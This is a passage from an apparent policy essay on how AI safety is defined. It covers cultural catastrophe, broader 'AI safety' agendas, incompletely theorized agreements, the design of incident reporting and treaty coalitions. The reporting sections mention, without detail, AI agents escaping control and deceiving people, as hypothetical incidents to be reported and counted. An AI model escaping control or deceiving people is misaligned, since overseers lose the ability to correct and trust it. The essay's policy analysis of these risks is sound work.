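Some readers will wonder why a disaster that kills 500 people should matter more if they were the last speakers of a language. A defender can extend the argument from survival, which is that people need to be alive to carry out their plans. Many plans also need other people. A woman who wants to raise her grandchildren in her own language, or bury her mother with the proper songs, can't do so after everyone else who knows them has died or been scattered.

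This reason doesn't require the state to judge one culture better than another, so it can pass Patten's test of neutral justification. However, if young people leave a village because they prefer city life, its customs may disappear without anyone wronging the villagers. The standard should therefore cover destruction by force or by a hazard that people could not reasonably escape, and exclude changes that members freely choose.

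With that limit, the standard would count what some Indigenous peoples have already suffered as a catastrophe, and it would cover AI-assisted campaigns to take children away from families that speak a minority language. It would not return any land or determine how much a government should spend on preventing the next such loss. If a laboratory's failure would endanger one small people and a dam's failure would endanger 50,000 members of a large one, calling both failures catastrophes would not settle whether to repair the laboratory or the dam first.

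Governments may still refuse to accept a revised standard. When they negotiated the Genocide Convention in the 1940s, they removed a ban on cultural genocide from the draft. Canada, which opposed the ban, was then running residential schools that separated Indigenous children from their families and languages.

### A wider meaning for "AI safety"

Researchers can make a similar repair without changing any threshold if they don't equate AI safety with preventing extinction. In a systematic review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found a great deal of research on practical problems in current systems, such as adversarial robustness (a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it) and interpretability (the study of how a system reaches its results). They see this work as an extension of older safety engineering.

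They think that tying safety to extinction can exclude researchers who care about other dangers, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the forecasts against safety measures in general. The last effect should worry anyone who fears extinction. A hospital manager who thinks rogue superintelligence is nonsense might still pay to test software against tampering, unless she has been told that such tests are only for people who take that threat seriously.

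*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a related view, that researchers should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. This answers the charge that the field treats present harms as marginal. But to judge work on its merits, researchers still need a way to compare a small chance of a huge disaster with a common injustice, and a broader definition of AI safety doesn't provide one.

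People on opposite sides object to the wider meaning of "safety". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana calls it "totally absurd" to confuse existential risk with who appears in AI-generated pictures. He thinks the confusion helps people who want more diversity programmes. His example is chosen to sound trivial, and a false arrest would sound less so. Still, he has a practical point. An agency that reports spending $50 million on "safety" may have spent nearly all of it on one kind of danger, and readers wouldn't know which.

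In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) raises a concern about justice. He discusses a speech in which Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked governments to address threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Even this broad definition of safety, he writes, "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'". If a welfare office wanted to use software to decide who loses benefits, a safety team would make the software more accurate, but a claimant might not want any software to make that decision.

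### Agreeing without a common reason

People may still agree on what to do even if no standard satisfies everyone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people can agree to protect an endangered species although some care about its rights, some about the ecosystem, and others about medicines its genes might yield. The philosopher Jacques Maritain said much the same of the human-rights talks of the 1940s, where people of opposed beliefs agreed on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

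Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They think it works best when action is urgent and the parties are not close to agreeing on principles. They admit that such an agreement is a stopgap, and that anyone who recommends one has already assumed that the matter is urgent. They also admit that a badly worded one may be another vague promise of "responsible AI development" that changes nothing.

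Incident reporting is a good test because it has supporters in several camps. In September 2026, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two days earlier, 22 political leaders, including those of South Africa, Kenya and Germany, had called for governments to share such reports and for independent evaluation of advanced models. Wiblin, who wants to prevent a catastrophe, sees signs in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that large majorities of both American parties might support mandatory reporting to Congress.

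Support also comes from a critic of the framing. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticizes the Security Council for discussing existential risk while neglecting inequality, jobs and online violence against women, and for hearing from nobody in civil society. Yet it says the Council should have considered the 22 leaders' proposal, which by its account includes independent evaluations and compulsory risk assessments before release.

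These people would probably want different things from a reporting system.

| Who | Why they would support reporting | What they would want in it |
|---|---|---|
| People who fear extinction | To learn from near misses | Reports of escapes and deception even when nobody is hurt |
| AI-ethics critics | To hold companies responsible for present harms | A right for injured people and workers to file reports and read the results |
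| Leading companies | To learn from rivals' accidents and keep public trust | One form for every country, and confidentiality |
| Countries without frontier companies | To learn about faults in systems they import | Prompt copies of reports, and help in understanding them |
| Indigenous organisations | To keep control of their communities' data | Reports of misuse, and a say over what officials publish |

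Most of these wishes are compatible. The same form can record both an escaped AI agent and a person wrongly refused a loan. But companies and their critics will disagree about how much of a report should be public. In American aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and get some protection from penalties. This encourages pilots to report honestly, but someone injured by an AI system may want the report as evidence in court. As a compromise, officials could keep technical details secret but give victims the facts about their own cases.

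The number of reports is a bigger problem. Suppose an agency can investigate 200 incidents a year. If companies have to report only loss of control and mass casualties, it might receive 100 reports and investigate them all. If anyone can report any harm, it might receive 10,000 reports, including 20 cases in which a system escaped control. If it then chose cases at random, it would investigate 2 percent of the reports and usually miss all 20 escapes.

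It could reserve 20 investigations for the escapes and use the other 180 for everything else. People concerned about present harms would lose about one investigation in ten compared with the random choice, and many might accept that. If there were 150 escapes, investigating them all would leave only 50 investigations for other harms. The parties would then be arguing about priorities again, but with a specific budget and actual reports to consider.

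### Would a wider standard lose its supporters?

Defenders of a narrow standard can object that its narrowness made agreement possible, as with the 2023 statement. If 95 percent of supporters accepted each of ten added demands, and objections to the demands were independent of one another, only about 60 percent would accept all ten.

Critics reply that many people never agreed to the narrow standard, at least as a first priority. Kenya, for example, signed the Bletchley Declaration without promising to put preventing catastrophe first. Campaigners who say that a wider standard would break the consensus are therefore right if they mean the consensus that survival matters, but wrong if they mean that it should come first, since there was no consensus on that.

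A broader agreement can also attract more governments. Of 100 governments, 70 might sign a narrow agreement on dangerous models. If adding promises of money and access to AI brought in 20 more but drove away five of the original 70, the total would rise to 85. But if those five included the United States and China, the agreement would cover hardly any frontier companies.

Recent declarations suggest that governments object more to strong commitments than to a broad agenda. The United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's text, which was broad but voluntary. It did not sign the 22 leaders' call, which was mostly about frontier models but asked UN members to explore a new institution with powers to set standards and verify compliance. China, Britain and France did not sign it either. An American official told the Security Council that his government opposed a global regulator. Dropping bias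 or development from a treaty might therefore do little to win Washington's support.

Negotiators could keep the narrow agreement and stop presenting it as the world's first priority. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Amodei also requested, could be short enough for nearly every government to sign. A separate agreement could cover discrimination, shared access or compensation for delay. No government would have to accept a complete ranking of AI's dangers, but those that most want the ban might lose interest in the second agreement once they had the first. Setting a date in the first treaty for the second negotiation would help a little, though the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament is a discouraging precedent.
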